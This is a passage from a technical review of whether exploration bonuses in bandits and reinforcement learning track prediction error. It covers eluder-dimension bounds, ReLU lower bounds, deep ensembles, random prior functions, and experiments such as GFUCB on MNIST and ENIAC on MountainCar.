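The width at an input can also shrink because of data about other inputs. Russo and Van Roy measure how far a function class allows this with the eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a function's values at the earlier inputs never determine its value at the next one to within a chosen tolerance.

An input x is ε-dependent on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and f' in the class that satisfy √Σ(f(xᵢ) − f'(xᵢ))² ≤ ε also differ by at most ε at x. Otherwise x is ε-independent of them. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some ε' ≥ ε, every input is ε'-independent of the ones before it.

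For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε). If the linear output passes through a fixed increasing curve, Russo and Van Roy's bound gains a factor of r², where r is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. For the logistic curve on inputs between −5 and 5, r² is about 1,400. If the curve has a flat part, r is infinite and the bound no longer applies.

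Some function classes are easy to predict but hard to search. Suppose exactly one of n inputs has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. Always predicting 0 is wrong at only one input, and the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of how much data prediction requires, is 1. Its eluder dimension is n, because observing a 0 at one input reveals almost nothing about the others. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) points out that if the inputs are all the points between 0 and 1, no algorithm does better than the worst possible regret.

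### How often the width can be large

Write D for the ε-eluder dimension. Russo and Van Roy prove that the number of rounds in which the width at the chosen input exceeds ε is at most

(4β²/ε² + 1) × D.

If the width at a new input exceeds ε, two functions in the confidence set differ there by more than ε. On any group of earlier inputs that the new input is ε-dependent on, these functions have a total squared gap above ε². Both are within β of f̂ on the past data, so their total squared gap over all of it is at most 4β². The past data therefore contains fewer than 4β²/ε² disjoint groups that the new input is ε-dependent on.

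We can sort the large-width inputs one at a time into K piles, placing each on a pile it is independent of. No pile can hold more than D inputs, so after at most K·D inputs, the next one depends on every pile. K must therefore be below 4β²/ε², which limits the number of large-width inputs.

With D = 10 and β = 10, the width can exceed 0.5 in at most 16,010 rounds and 0.1 in at most 400,010. Making the threshold five times smaller raises this limit about 25 times, just as making the standard error of an average five times smaller takes 25 times as many samples. The average width over n rounds is at most about 4β√(D/n), which is 1.26 after 10,000 rounds and 0.126 after a million.

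### Why this gives no rate at a fixed input

Like the elliptical potential lemma, this bound covers only the inputs the algorithm encounters. It limits how many large widths occur but not when, so a large width could still appear after a million small ones.

Suppose each function in a class equals 1 at exactly one of 1,000 inputs and 0 at the rest, and the training data contains only the first 500 inputs, all with the value 0. The width at each of the other 500 inputs stays at 1 however often the first 500 are sampled. Predicting 0 is correct at all but one of these untried inputs, yet the bonus is equally large at all of them, so it cannot rank them by error.

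The proof does show that the width at a fixed input x is at most ε once the data contains 4β²/ε² separate groups of examples, each of which x is ε-dependent on. If every m new examples supply another such group at every scale ε, the width after n examples is at most 2β√(m/n). For a linear model with d features and evenly spread inputs of length 1, m is d, and this bound is exactly twice the elliptical bonus. For a neural network, there is no general way to find m.

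*Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2021) presents ENIAC, an algorithm that needs only the count. ENIAC trains a critic, a model that predicts the total future reward of each action in each situation. The bonus is 1/(1−γ) wherever the width of the critic's function class reaches a threshold, and zero elsewhere, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 the bonus is 100, the largest discounted total an agent can collect if each reward is at most 1. As data accumulates at an input, the bonus stays at 100 and then drops straight to 0, so in this form it does not, by design, shrink at the same rate as prediction error.

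ENIAC still finds a near-optimal policy, because exploration only requires separating situations that the data covers from those it doesn't. The guaranteed sample size grows with the square of the eluder dimension, the square of log N, and the eighth power of one over the target accuracy. For γ = 0.99 and a target within 1 of the optimum, the factors from γ alone multiply to at least 10³². The guaranteed sample size is an upper limit on what the algorithm needs, and no experiment could use it to set the bonus.

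### A single neuron can have an enormous eluder dimension

Dong, Yang and Ma prove in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the eluder dimension of very small neural networks grows exponentially with the number of input features. They consider ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant and replace negative results with zero. One example is max(θ'x − 0.9, 0), where θ and x both have length 1. It is zero unless x points in nearly the same direction as θ, and its highest value is 0.1.

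A 20-dimensional space contains a set of at least 70 million directions such that a neuron pointing at any one of them outputs zero at all the others. A learner could test these directions one after another, get zero each time, and still be unable to rule out a neuron that points at the next one. The class of these neurons has only 20 adjustable weights, but its eluder dimension is therefore around 70 million or more for any ε below 0.1.

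Dong and colleagues state a general lower bound of order ε^−(d−1). Two of their neurons overlap unless their directions are at least √(2ε) apart, so the construction seems to give an exponent of only (d−1)/2, though the bound is exponential in d either way.

*Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the eluder dimension grows as a power of the number of rounds T when ε is set to 1/T, as in the standard regret proof. In three or more dimensions, the regret bound then grows at least as fast as T, so it no longer shows that the algorithm learns anything.

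This failure concerns an upper bound, which can be loose, but Dong and colleagues also give an example in which the width itself stays large. The true reward of an action a is linear, θ₁'a/64, so it never exceeds 1/64. The model class also allows an extra neuron, α·max(θ₂'a − 31/32, 0), with α between 0 and 1. The true α is 0, and there is no noise.

A learner that assumed α = 0 would know the reward everywhere after about d well-chosen actions. But the data cannot rule out a neuron that points in an untried direction, so the bonus there stays at 1/32 or more, which is twice the best true reward. UCB therefore keeps trying such directions. Each trial rules out only a small share of the remaining neurons, and there are on the order of 2^d directions to check.

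| | After about d actions | After many more |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the linear fit | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus in an untried direction | at least 1/32 | at least 1/32 |

No bonus smaller than this one covers the error for every function in the class, because if the hidden neuron existed, the error in its direction would be 1/32. Dong and colleagues prove that when the reward really is a single hidden neuron, every algorithm needs exponentially many samples to find its peak. The width measures how large the error could be under the least favourable function that fits the data. The confidence set treats all functions that fit equally, so a user who wants the bonus to follow the actual error needs some reason to think that the least favourable ones are unlikely.

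### Where trained networks break the assumptions

The coverage proof requires the true function to be in the class. Suppose instead that every function in the class differs from the truth by a root-mean-square distance of at least 0.1 over the training inputs. The total squared gap between f̂ and the truth is then at least 0.01n, which exceeds β² = 100 after 10,000 examples. From then on, the width can fall below the error and keep shrinking, as it does for the straight line fitted to a parabola. This is less of a worry for a large network because it can represent a wide range of functions, but a wider class also has a larger covering number and usually a larger eluder dimension.

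Feng and colleagues can weaken the assumption for ENIAC. Their policy guarantee still holds, with an extra error term, if the critic that best fits the agent's own data also predicts well in the situations an optimal policy visits. This condition concerns the policy's decisions and does not restore the guarantee that the bonus covers the prediction error at each input.

The proofs also assume that f̂ is the exact best fit and that the width is the exact maximum over the confidence set, but gradient descent guarantees neither. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation of GFUCB searches only a very small part of the set around f̂ and uses a radius much smaller than the theoretical one, while Feng and colleagues approximate the width by training a second network. An incomplete search can only underestimate the width, whereas the theoretical radius and the worst-case class make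 it too large. If a computed width is about the size of the error, that may be because these effects cancel and because of tuning, and the proofs give no reason to expect the balance to hold as the data grows.

### What later work does instead

Some algorithms avoid using the width. SquareCB, by Foster and Rakhlin, needs no confidence set. It is less likely to choose an option the further that option's predicted value is below the highest prediction, but its regret bound grows with the number of options or the dimension of the action space. Dong and colleagues propose ViOlin, which repeatedly fits a model and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The model must also predict the slope and curvature of the reward.

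ViOlin's guarantee depends on sequential Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random plus and minus signs on inputs that an opponent picks one at a time. This complexity grows only polynomially for two-layer networks. The tradeoff is that ViOlin is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum, where no small change to the action helps, and the proof assumes noiseless rewards. Both algorithms choose actions without estimating the error at an input, so they don't show whether a bonus could match that error.

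*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* likewise treats the eluder dimension as sometimes too pessimistic and shows that a modified algorithm can do better on a class of single neurons.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, keep the confidence set but refine the measure. They study logistic models in which even the best option rarely succeeds, such as ads that few people click. In these models, the ordinary eluder dimension can grow exponentially with S, the maximum length of the weight vector. The exponent in their lower bound is min(S, d − 1)/4,300, so the proven growth is noticeable only when both S and d are in the thousands.

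They then restrict the dimension to small differences from the true function, which reduces it to about d times a logarithm. A factor of e^S remains in the regret bound, but only in a term that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The result still requires the true function to be in the class. The restriction would not help with the ReLU example, because neurons with ever smaller peaks are close to the zero function and just as hard to find.

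Most practical methods use ensemble disagreement as the bonus instead of searching over all functions that fit the data. This disagreement depends on which functions training produces, so its relation to the prediction error needs a separate proof.

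## Proofs about ensembles

The most common kind of ensemble is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), deep ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, though their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. In the proofs, however, disagreement among the networks follows prediction error only under certain conditions, most of which concern the source of the ensemble's randomness.

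### How an ensemble produces a bonus

To build a deep ensemble, a researcher trains the same network several times, often five or ten, on the same data. Each run starts from different random weights and goes through the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions.

In regression, where the output is a number, the disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions, and the bonus is its square root. If two members predict 3.4 and 3.6, the variance is 0.01 and the bonus is 0.1. Members can also estimate the noise in the outcome, and the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average of those estimates.

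In classification, the usual measure is mutual information, which equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Suppose one member gives a label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The average is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.509, so the mutual information is 0.102. If both members had given the label 0.7, the mutual information would be zero, although the average prediction would have the same entropy.

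The members' average squared error exactly equals the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction plus the variance among the members' predictions. If the two members above predict 3.4 and 3.6 and the true value is 3.5, their average squared error is 0.01 and the squared error of the ensemble's average is 0. If the true value is 5, these errors are 2.26 and 2.25. The variance is 0.01 in both cases.

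Disagreement therefore measures how much the average improves on a typical member. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, note that the same identity holds for the Brier score, a squared-error measure for classifiers. Disagreement is a good bonus for the ensemble's average only if the error that averaging removes predicts the remaining error well.

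### All members share the same data

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) attributes an ensemble's disagreement to the random starting points of training. For simple models, the starting point doesn't affect the result. For example, if each member estimates a quantity by minimising squared error on the same n noisy readings, every member ends up at the mean of the readings. The disagreement is therefore zero at every n, although the mean still has an error.

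In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression. If the loss has a single minimum, all members reach it, so the ensemble represents no uncertainty. Members of a neural network ensemble still disagree somewhat, because the loss has many minima and different starting points lead to different ones.

A bonus based on randomness in the model may not shrink as data grows. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and to save computation, some researchers use the spread of its predictions with different parts switched off instead of training an ensemble. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that at a fixed dropout rate, this spread stays the same if every example in the dataset appears 100 times instead of once. A bonus that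 treated those copies as separate observations would shrink about tenfold.

### Disagreement can vanish while the error stays

Young proves that training can remove an ensemble's disagreement without removing its error. The proof uses the same hidden coin toss to set the type-1 labels but adds noise, so that a type-1 label is 1 with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. The uncertainty due to the toss is then 0.368 nats, compared with 0.693 (log 2) without the noise. Type-0 data still cannot reduce this uncertainty, but ten labelled type-1 examples bring it below 0.007 nats.

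Young considers networks that train on many simulated copies of this problem, each with its own toss. A network that cannot see the toss does best by predicting 0.5. If training is consistent, meaning that more training brings each network closer to the best prediction, every member ends up at 0.5 and the disagreement falls to zero. The true probability is always 0.1 or 0.9, so the error of that prediction is always 0.4.

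An ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly would have half its members predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9, and its mutual information would be the correct 0.368 nats. Training removes this spread because each member separately gets a lower loss by predicting 0.5.

Young checked this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.3681. The starting value came from the random initial weights and was unrelated to the coin toss. The experiment varied the amount of training but kept the size of each simulated dataset fixed, so it is evidence about the level of disagreement, not about how fast it changes as data grows.

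The true uncertainty can even rise with more data. In another of Young's examples, two hypotheses agree about a function between −3 and 3 but differ in how strongly it varies outside that range. At a query of 4, the mutual information between the right hypothesis and the label rose from 0.0115 with 2 examples from inside the range to 0.0145 with 32. The extra examples made each hypothesis's prediction at 4 more precise, so the two were easier to tell apart there. Mutual information measures only the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, so the total prediction error may still have fallen.

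### Disagreement can come entirely from the starting weights

An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one fixed dataset, usually with more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Young analyses a linear model of this kind, with noiseless labels and starting weights drawn at random with standard deviation α. Gradient descent changes the weights only along the directions of the training inputs and leaves the rest at their starting values. The variance of the members' predictions at a query x⋆ is then

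α²‖P_N x⋆‖²,

where P_N x⋆ is the part of the query at right angles to every training input, and the bars denote its length.

Suppose a model has two weights and its only training input is (1, 0). Training determines the first weight exactly and never changes the second. At the query (0.6, 0.8), P_N x⋆ is (0, 0.8), so the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8α. The bonus is 0.08 with α = 0.1 and 8 with α = 10. If the true second weight is drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of a large ensemble has a root-mean-square error of 0.8. The bonus equals this error only at α = 1, but researchers normally choose α to make training work well.

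Young tested the formula with 60 features, 20 examples and 256 members. Across starting scales from about 0.03 to 10, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9 percent.

Young concludes that disagreement follows the training procedure and not the epistemic uncertainty. This is true of the size of the disagreement, but the formula seems to do better at ranking queries and at shrinking at the right rate. If the true weights are equally spread in all directions with standard deviation τ, the root-mean-square error is τ‖P_N x⋆‖, so the bonus is the error multiplied by α/τ at every query and every dataset size. With 60 features, α = 0.1, τ = 1 and random inputs of length 1, the typical bonus falls from 0.082 at 20 examples to 0.058 at 40, while the error falls from 0.82 to 0.58. Multiplying the bonus by 10 would correct it at both sizes.

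This match depends on noiseless labels. With noise, all members fit the same noisy labels, so the noise increases their error but not their disagreement. Once the examples cover all 60 directions, exact training gives every member the same weights and the bonus drops to zero. With 240 examples spread evenly over the 60 directions and noise of standard deviation 1, the typical error would still be 0.5.

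Young notes that practical ensembles fall between the two cases because researchers stop training early and tune the starting scale. The theorems therefore don't predict what a given network ensemble will do, but they show that its disagreement can be too large or too small for reasons unrelated to the data.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from training

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an explanation of why deep ensembles nevertheless work well in practice. They start with the mutual information of a full Bayesian model, which is the quantity that ensembles try to approximate. For a model with smooth, identifiable parameters that can represent the truth, they prove that with n examples it is approximately

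(1/2n) × the sum over classes of σ_k²/p_k.

Here p_k is the true probability of class k at the test input, and σ_k²/n is the variance in its predicted probability due to the limited data.

For a coin with an unknown chance p of heads, σ_k² is p(1 − p) for both sides and the sum is exactly 1. After n flips, the mutual information is then about 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 flips and 0.00125 after 400. The expected excess error of an estimated frequency, measured by log loss, is also about 1/(2n). In this classical setting the uncertainty and the excess error fall at the same rate, and their square roots fall as 1/√n.

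Jain and Bates then estimate the mutual information with the bootstrap, which imitates new training sets by randomly reweighting the existing one. They train a model on each reweighted dataset and compute the mutual information among the models. Under similar conditions, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian value approaches 1 as n grows.

A neural network's predictions also depend on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and data order. Jain and Bates therefore trained networks with several seeds on every reweighted dataset, which splits the bootstrap estimate into two parts. The spread among seeds on the same dataset measures training randomness, and the spread among the average predictions for different datasets measures the effect of data sampling. A deep ensemble reproduces only the training randomness, because all its networks are trained on the original dataset.

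They ran the comparison on four classification tasks. The second and third columns below give the slopes of lines fitted through the origin, with the training part set to 1. The last column gives the ensemble's estimate divided by the sum of the two parts.

| Task | Data-sampling part | Deep ensemble's estimate | Ensemble as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photos) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
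| ImageNet (1.28 million photos) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| ISIC (900 skin-lesion images) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| AG News (120,000 articles) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

The ensemble's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.96 with the training part. Using few seeds probably inflates the data-sampling part, because an average over four seeds, as on ImageNet, still contains about a quarter of the variance due to training. The ensemble's true share may therefore be somewhat higher.

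Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate, but their proof and experiments concern different situations. For large n, a model that meets the proof's conditions has essentially one best set of weights, so thorough training would leave almost no variation between seeds. The bootstrap estimate would then consist almost entirely of variation from data sampling, which a deep ensemble doesn't measure. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiable parameters are doubtful assumptions for deep networks. Their experiments are better evidence that most of the variation in networks comes from training than that this variation has the right size.

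Averaging networks reduces the variance that comes from random seeds. In regression, if seeds contribute a variance of 1 and data sampling contributes 0.4, a single network has a variance of 1.4, while the average of ten networks has 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The ensemble's disagreement would still be about 1, so it could overstate the variance of the average while missing its largest component, the 0.4 from data sampling.

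### Calibrated ensembles disagree as often as they are wrong

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, prove a more direct link between disagreement and error. They measure disagreement as the share of inputs to which two networks assign different labels, which can be computed without knowing the correct labels. In their experiments, it was close to the networks' test error. Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights had a disagreement rate of 30.7 percent and a test error of 33.7 percent. When the training images also differed, the disagreement rate was 34.8 percent and the test error was 33.6 percent.

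The proof requires the ensemble to be calibrated. Here, this means that among the inputs where a share q of all possible trained networks choose a given label, that label is correct for a share q. For example, among all inputs where 80 percent of networks choose label A, A is correct for 80 percent.

1. Two random networks disagree on such an input if one chooses A and the other B. The probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
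2. Because the ensemble is calibrated, A is correct for 80 percent of these inputs. A random network is wrong on 20 percent of them.
3. B is correct for the other 20 percent, and a random network is wrong there with probability 0.8.
4. The average test error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as the disagreement rate.

For any share q, both rates are 2q(1 − q). They are equal for every q, so they are also equal over the whole dataset. If the ensemble is not perfectly calibrated, the gap between the two rates is at most the ensemble's calibration error. For the CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights, this bound was 0.098 and the actual gap was 0.030.

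If an ensemble stays calibrated as its training set grows, its average disagreement and average test error fall at the same rate. This is the strongest positive result about using ensembles for bonuses. It applies to any model and any source of randomness, and the test inputs can come from a different distribution if the ensemble is calibrated there.

The match between average disagreement and average error does not extend to single inputs. In the example, the probability that a random network is wrong is 0.2 on some inputs and 0.8 on others, but the disagreement is 0.32 on all of them. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that many real inputs have more disagreement than error and many others have less, and that these differences cancel out overall.

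Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because calibration has to hold on the new data and checking it requires the labels the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the published version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, both on ordinary test images and on a dataset from a different source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical relationship looks stronger than the theorem can explain.

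Their other objection, which matters more for bonuses, is that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, including label noise. Suppose a label is a fair coin flip and a single network correctly gives each outcome a 50 percent probability. Two labels drawn from this prediction differ half the time, and each is wrong half the time. The two rates are therefore exactly equal, although the network has nothing left to learn. An exploration bonus based on the disagreement rate would have the noisy-TV problem.

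The same calculation shows why Jiang and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Young's. When every member predicts 50 percent for a type-1 input, labels drawn from those predictions disagree half the time, which is also the error rate. The mutual information is nonetheless zero because the predicted probabilities are identical. The ensemble's disagreement therefore depends on whether one compares labels or probabilities.

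### What disagreement adds to a single network's uncertainty

An ensemble's total uncertainty includes the uncertainty of its individual members, so the total can be a good estimate even if disagreement among the members contributes little. Abe and colleagues separated the members' own uncertainty from their disagreement by measuring uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. If two members give one of two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average uncertainty is 0.34 and the variance is 0.08. These add up to 0.42, the uncertainty of the average prediction of 0.7.

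Abe and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks, with ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As earlier studies had reported, the ensembles' variance was larger on images from a shifted source than on ordinary test images. But when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the variance was almost the same for both sources. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. In a separate check, exact Bayesian inference gave a larger variance on unfamiliar inputs even when individual uncertainty was held equal in this way.

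They also compared averaging four small networks with using one larger network, and the two approaches had similar overall scores on CIFAR-10. Across images, the improvement from averaging had a correlation of 0.81 with the improvement from the larger network. Disagreement between networks therefore seems to indicate where the chosen network is too small or too variable. More data would not necessarily remove that part of its error.

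Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall, so it can still be useful for ranking, but these results suggest that much of this signal is also available from a single network. The shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data, so the tests are less informative about entirely unfamiliar inputs, for which exploration bonuses matter most.

### Random prior functions

Osband and colleagues propose adding the missing randomness deliberately. Each ensemble member gets its own fixed, untrained random network, called a prior function, and predicts by adding this network's output to that of a trainable network. Training adjusts only the trainable network, so that the sum fits the member's own noisy version of the data. With enough data at an input, the trainable network cancels the prior function there and the members agree. Far from the data, training doesn't force this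 cancellation, so the members can keep their different predictions.

For a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, each ensemble member is provably an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. The standard deviation of predictions across many members is then the elliptical bonus without its radius. The noise added to the labels reproduces the variance part of ridge regression's error, and the random priors reproduce the average squared bias.

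The table shows what each contributes in the earlier example with two features, σ = λ = 1 and all training inputs equal to (1, 0). The last row also gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over true weights drawn from the prior.

| Randomness among members | Bonus at (1, 0), n = 99 | Bonus at (1, 0), n = 399 | Bonus at (0, 1), any n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise on the labels | 0.0995 | 0.0499 | 0 |
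| Random priors | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |

Label noise alone gives nearly the right bonus where data exists, but none where it doesn't. Random priors alone give the right bonus in the direction without data, but in the direction with data their bonus falls as 1/n, which is too fast. Making the priors ten times larger would correct the bonus at (1, 0) for n = 99, but at n = 399 that bonus would be 0.025 when the error is 0.05. It would also raise the bonus at (0, 1) from 1, the correct value, to 10.

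Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a more general limit for ensembles that have priors but no label noise and whose average prediction is the correct Bayesian one. Such an ensemble's distribution can match the true posterior only if the data is equally informative about every direction, relative to the noise. If the average signal-to-noise ratio per example is 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the lower bound on the mismatch approaches 0.83 nats as data accumulates, for any prior scale.

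Their experiments with neural networks mostly agree. They scored the ensembles on joint predictions, which cover several labels at once. A joint prediction can distinguish a fair coin from a coin that has either two heads or two tails, although both have a 50 percent chance of heads on a single flip. On synthetic problems with 100 input features, adding priors improved joint predictions considerably, but single-label predictions were no better than those of one network. Randomly reweighting the examples for each member helped further when label noise differed across inputs. A test of single-label accuracy could therefore miss most of the benefit of a better bonus.

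Osband and colleagues tested the method on tasks where an agent must take many correct steps before it receives any reward. Without priors, all ensemble members can learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. Their disagreement disappears and the agent has no reason to explore. On chain-like tasks of up to 60 steps, only the ensemble with added prior functions scaled to the long versions. Regularizing each network towards its own random starting weights, which is equivalent to adding a prior function in the linear case, did much worse.

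The guarantee does not carry over to non-linear networks, so users have to choose several settings themselves:

- **Prior scale.** It directly sets the size of the bonus where there is no data. Osband and colleagues multiply the prior function by a constant and find that exploration in the game Montezuma's Revenge depends on its value. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the best scale separately for each CIFAR-10 problem.
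- **Label noise.** The added noise should match the noise in the real data, at each input if it varies. Osband and colleagues instead gave each member a random half of the data in their reinforcement-learning experiments.
- **Number of members.** If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from ten members is typically off by about 24 percent, and one from twenty by about 16 percent. Osband and colleagues found that larger ensembles did better, but that the benefit levelled off fairly early.
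- **Shape of the prior.** The prior function determines how quickly the bonus grows with distance from the data.

The shape is hard to control with an ordinary random network. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, fitted ensembles to a curve with data in separate clusters. A plain ten-member ensemble showed almost no uncertainty between the clusters, and neither did an ensemble with standard random-network priors. They attribute the second failure to the priors being almost straight lines over the whole range. A member that fits a straight line at two clusters also fits it in between.

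Their replacement is a random network that approximates a Gaussian process with a chosen lengthscale, the distance over which the function can change substantially. In an exact Gaussian process with a prior standard deviation of 1, a noiseless observation one unit away leaves a bonus of 0.99 if the lengthscale is 0.5, 0.47 if it is 2, and 0.10 if it is 10. The data is the same in all three cases, so a user who doesn't know roughly how fast the true function varies could get a bonus that is wrong by a factor of ten.

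Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a network that predicts long-term reward trains partly on its own predictions for the next step. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that the random prior then enters the training target, so the trainable network has to fit the real reward plus the discounted prior value at the next step, minus the prior value at the current step. The prior terms act as noise and can destabilise learning. They avoid this by training separate networks to predict the expected reward, cancel the prior, and carry the remaining uncertainty back from later steps.

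## Experiments that compare bonus and error on the same inputs

The proofs do not establish how closely a trained network's bonus follows its error. Measuring this requires the true expected value at each input, which ordinary datasets do not contain. Lu and colleagues set the rewards themselves, so they know these values. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimate them from many human labels per image. Jiménez and colleagues generate data from a formula.

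### A bonus from fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues tested GFUCB, their algorithm for playing several bandit problems at once, on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each round, the agent picks one of several images in every task. It receives a base reward between 0 and 1, determined by the digit, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A 7 might be worth 0.7 in one task and 0.2 in another, but every task depends on telling digits apart. Because all images of a digit have the same true value within a task, the prediction error at any image is easy to compute.

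The predictor is a small convolutional network. To find the bonus at an image, the researchers take four steps:

1. They copy the trained network.
2. They change the copy's weights by gradient steps that raise its prediction for this image.
3. Along the way, they add up the squared differences between the copy's and the original's predictions on all past data. If the sum exceeds a budget, they penalise the excess with a weight of 30.
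4. After 200 small steps, they subtract the original's prediction for the image from the copy's. The difference is the bonus.

The budget at round t is 0.4·log(0.5t + 2), or 1.85 at round 200. The copy approximates the most optimistic function that still fits the data, so the method estimates the upper half of the width without listing the functions in the confidence set.

A simple case shows why this bonus should shrink with data. Suppose the network treats n past images the same as the new one, and the gradient steps change its predictions only on these images. Raising those predictions by b uses nb² of the budget, so the prediction on the new image can rise by √(budget/n) before the penalty starts. With a budget of 1.85, that is 0.30 for n = 20 and 0.096 for n = 200. The prediction on an image unlike any past one can rise much further. In practice, the 200 gradient steps may end before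 the drift reaches the budget, and the size of the bonus then depends on the step size and the number of steps.

Lu and colleagues tuned the budget for good results on a single task, which left it far below the squared radius in their proof. With ten tasks and ten shared features, the first term of that radius alone is about 100. But the proof allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1, a hundred times the standard deviation in the experiment. Russo and Van Roy's formula, 8σ² log(N/δ) with N the covering number, accounts for the noise level and gives 1.85 when log(N/δ) is about 2,300. A value of 2,300 is still low for a convolutional network, but the gap between the budget and the theory is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

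### What the digit experiment measured

For the first test, Lu and colleagues computed the error and the bonus on 100 MNIST test images, using the network from round 200, after 2,000 samples. The bonus was larger than the error for almost all of the images, and images with larger errors tended to have larger bonuses. This is direct evidence for coverage and ranking, but the sample is small. If the bonus covered 98 of 100 images, for example, the true share could be from about 93 to 99.8 percent.

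In the second test, they increased the training data from 10 to 20,000 samples, and the average bonus over a fixed set of 100 test images fell. They contrast this with Dong and colleagues' proof that a network's eluder dimension can be exponentially large, in which case the bonus could have stayed the same at every training size. They conjecture that real images are much more regular than the worst case and that gradient steps reach only functions close to the trained network.

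Lu and colleagues did not plot the error against the number of samples, so the second test does not show whether the bonus and the error fall at the same rate. The budget formula gives some idea of what to expect. If each round adds ten samples, the root-mean-square drift that the budget allows per past sample falls from 0.19 at 10 samples to 0.012 at 20,000. Because the budget itself grows, this is only a 16-fold fall, compared with 45-fold for an error that shrinks as 1/√n. A network's error need not follow 1/√n, so only a measured error curve could show whether the two rates match.

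Because the search stays near the trained network, the full width could still be large even though the bonus fell. The test images also come from the same source as the training images, so the experiment contains no off-support inputs, where a bonus that matches the error should stay large.

A network trained on one task learned features that mostly distinguished the valuable digits 9, 8 and 7. A network trained on ten tasks learned to separate all ten digits, and a linear layer on top of its features could correctly classify more than 95 percent of test images. With the single-task network, data about one low-value digit would probably shrink the bonus for the others too. This does little harm while those digits have low values, but the bonus would be too small if their values changed.

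### A bonus that keeps its size

Feng and colleagues use a related heuristic for ENIAC, but compute the bonuses for a whole batch of inputs at once. They freeze one copy of a network and train the other to differ from it as much as possible on the batch, with a penalty for differing on past data. The gap between the two networks at an input approximates the width. Because the networks start identical, the squared gap has no gradient at first, so Feng and colleagues add a small extra term to start the training.

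They then divide each gap by the largest one in the batch and multiply by 0.5. If a batch has two inputs with gaps of 0.8 and 0.2, their bonuses are 0.5 and 0.125. If more data shrinks the gaps to 0.08 and 0.02, the bonuses do not change. The rescaling keeps the ranking within a batch but discards the size of the gaps, so this bonus cannot shrink at the same rate as the error, even if the gaps do.

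Feng and colleagues tested ENIAC on MountainCar, a control task in which an agent must drive a car to the top of a hill. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the top and a small penalty for every action, so it may learn to do nothing. They ran ten random seeds for each of three value network depths, and ENIAC reached high rewards with two, four and six layers. An algorithm whose kernel-based bonus does not depend on the value network did well with two layers but became slower and less reliable with more.

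The experiment measures reward, not prediction error. One baseline had a bonus of zero everywhere and explored only by starting from situations that earlier policies had reached, yet it also did well with two layers. High reward on this task is therefore weak evidence that a bonus matches the error.

### Excess error on images with many labels

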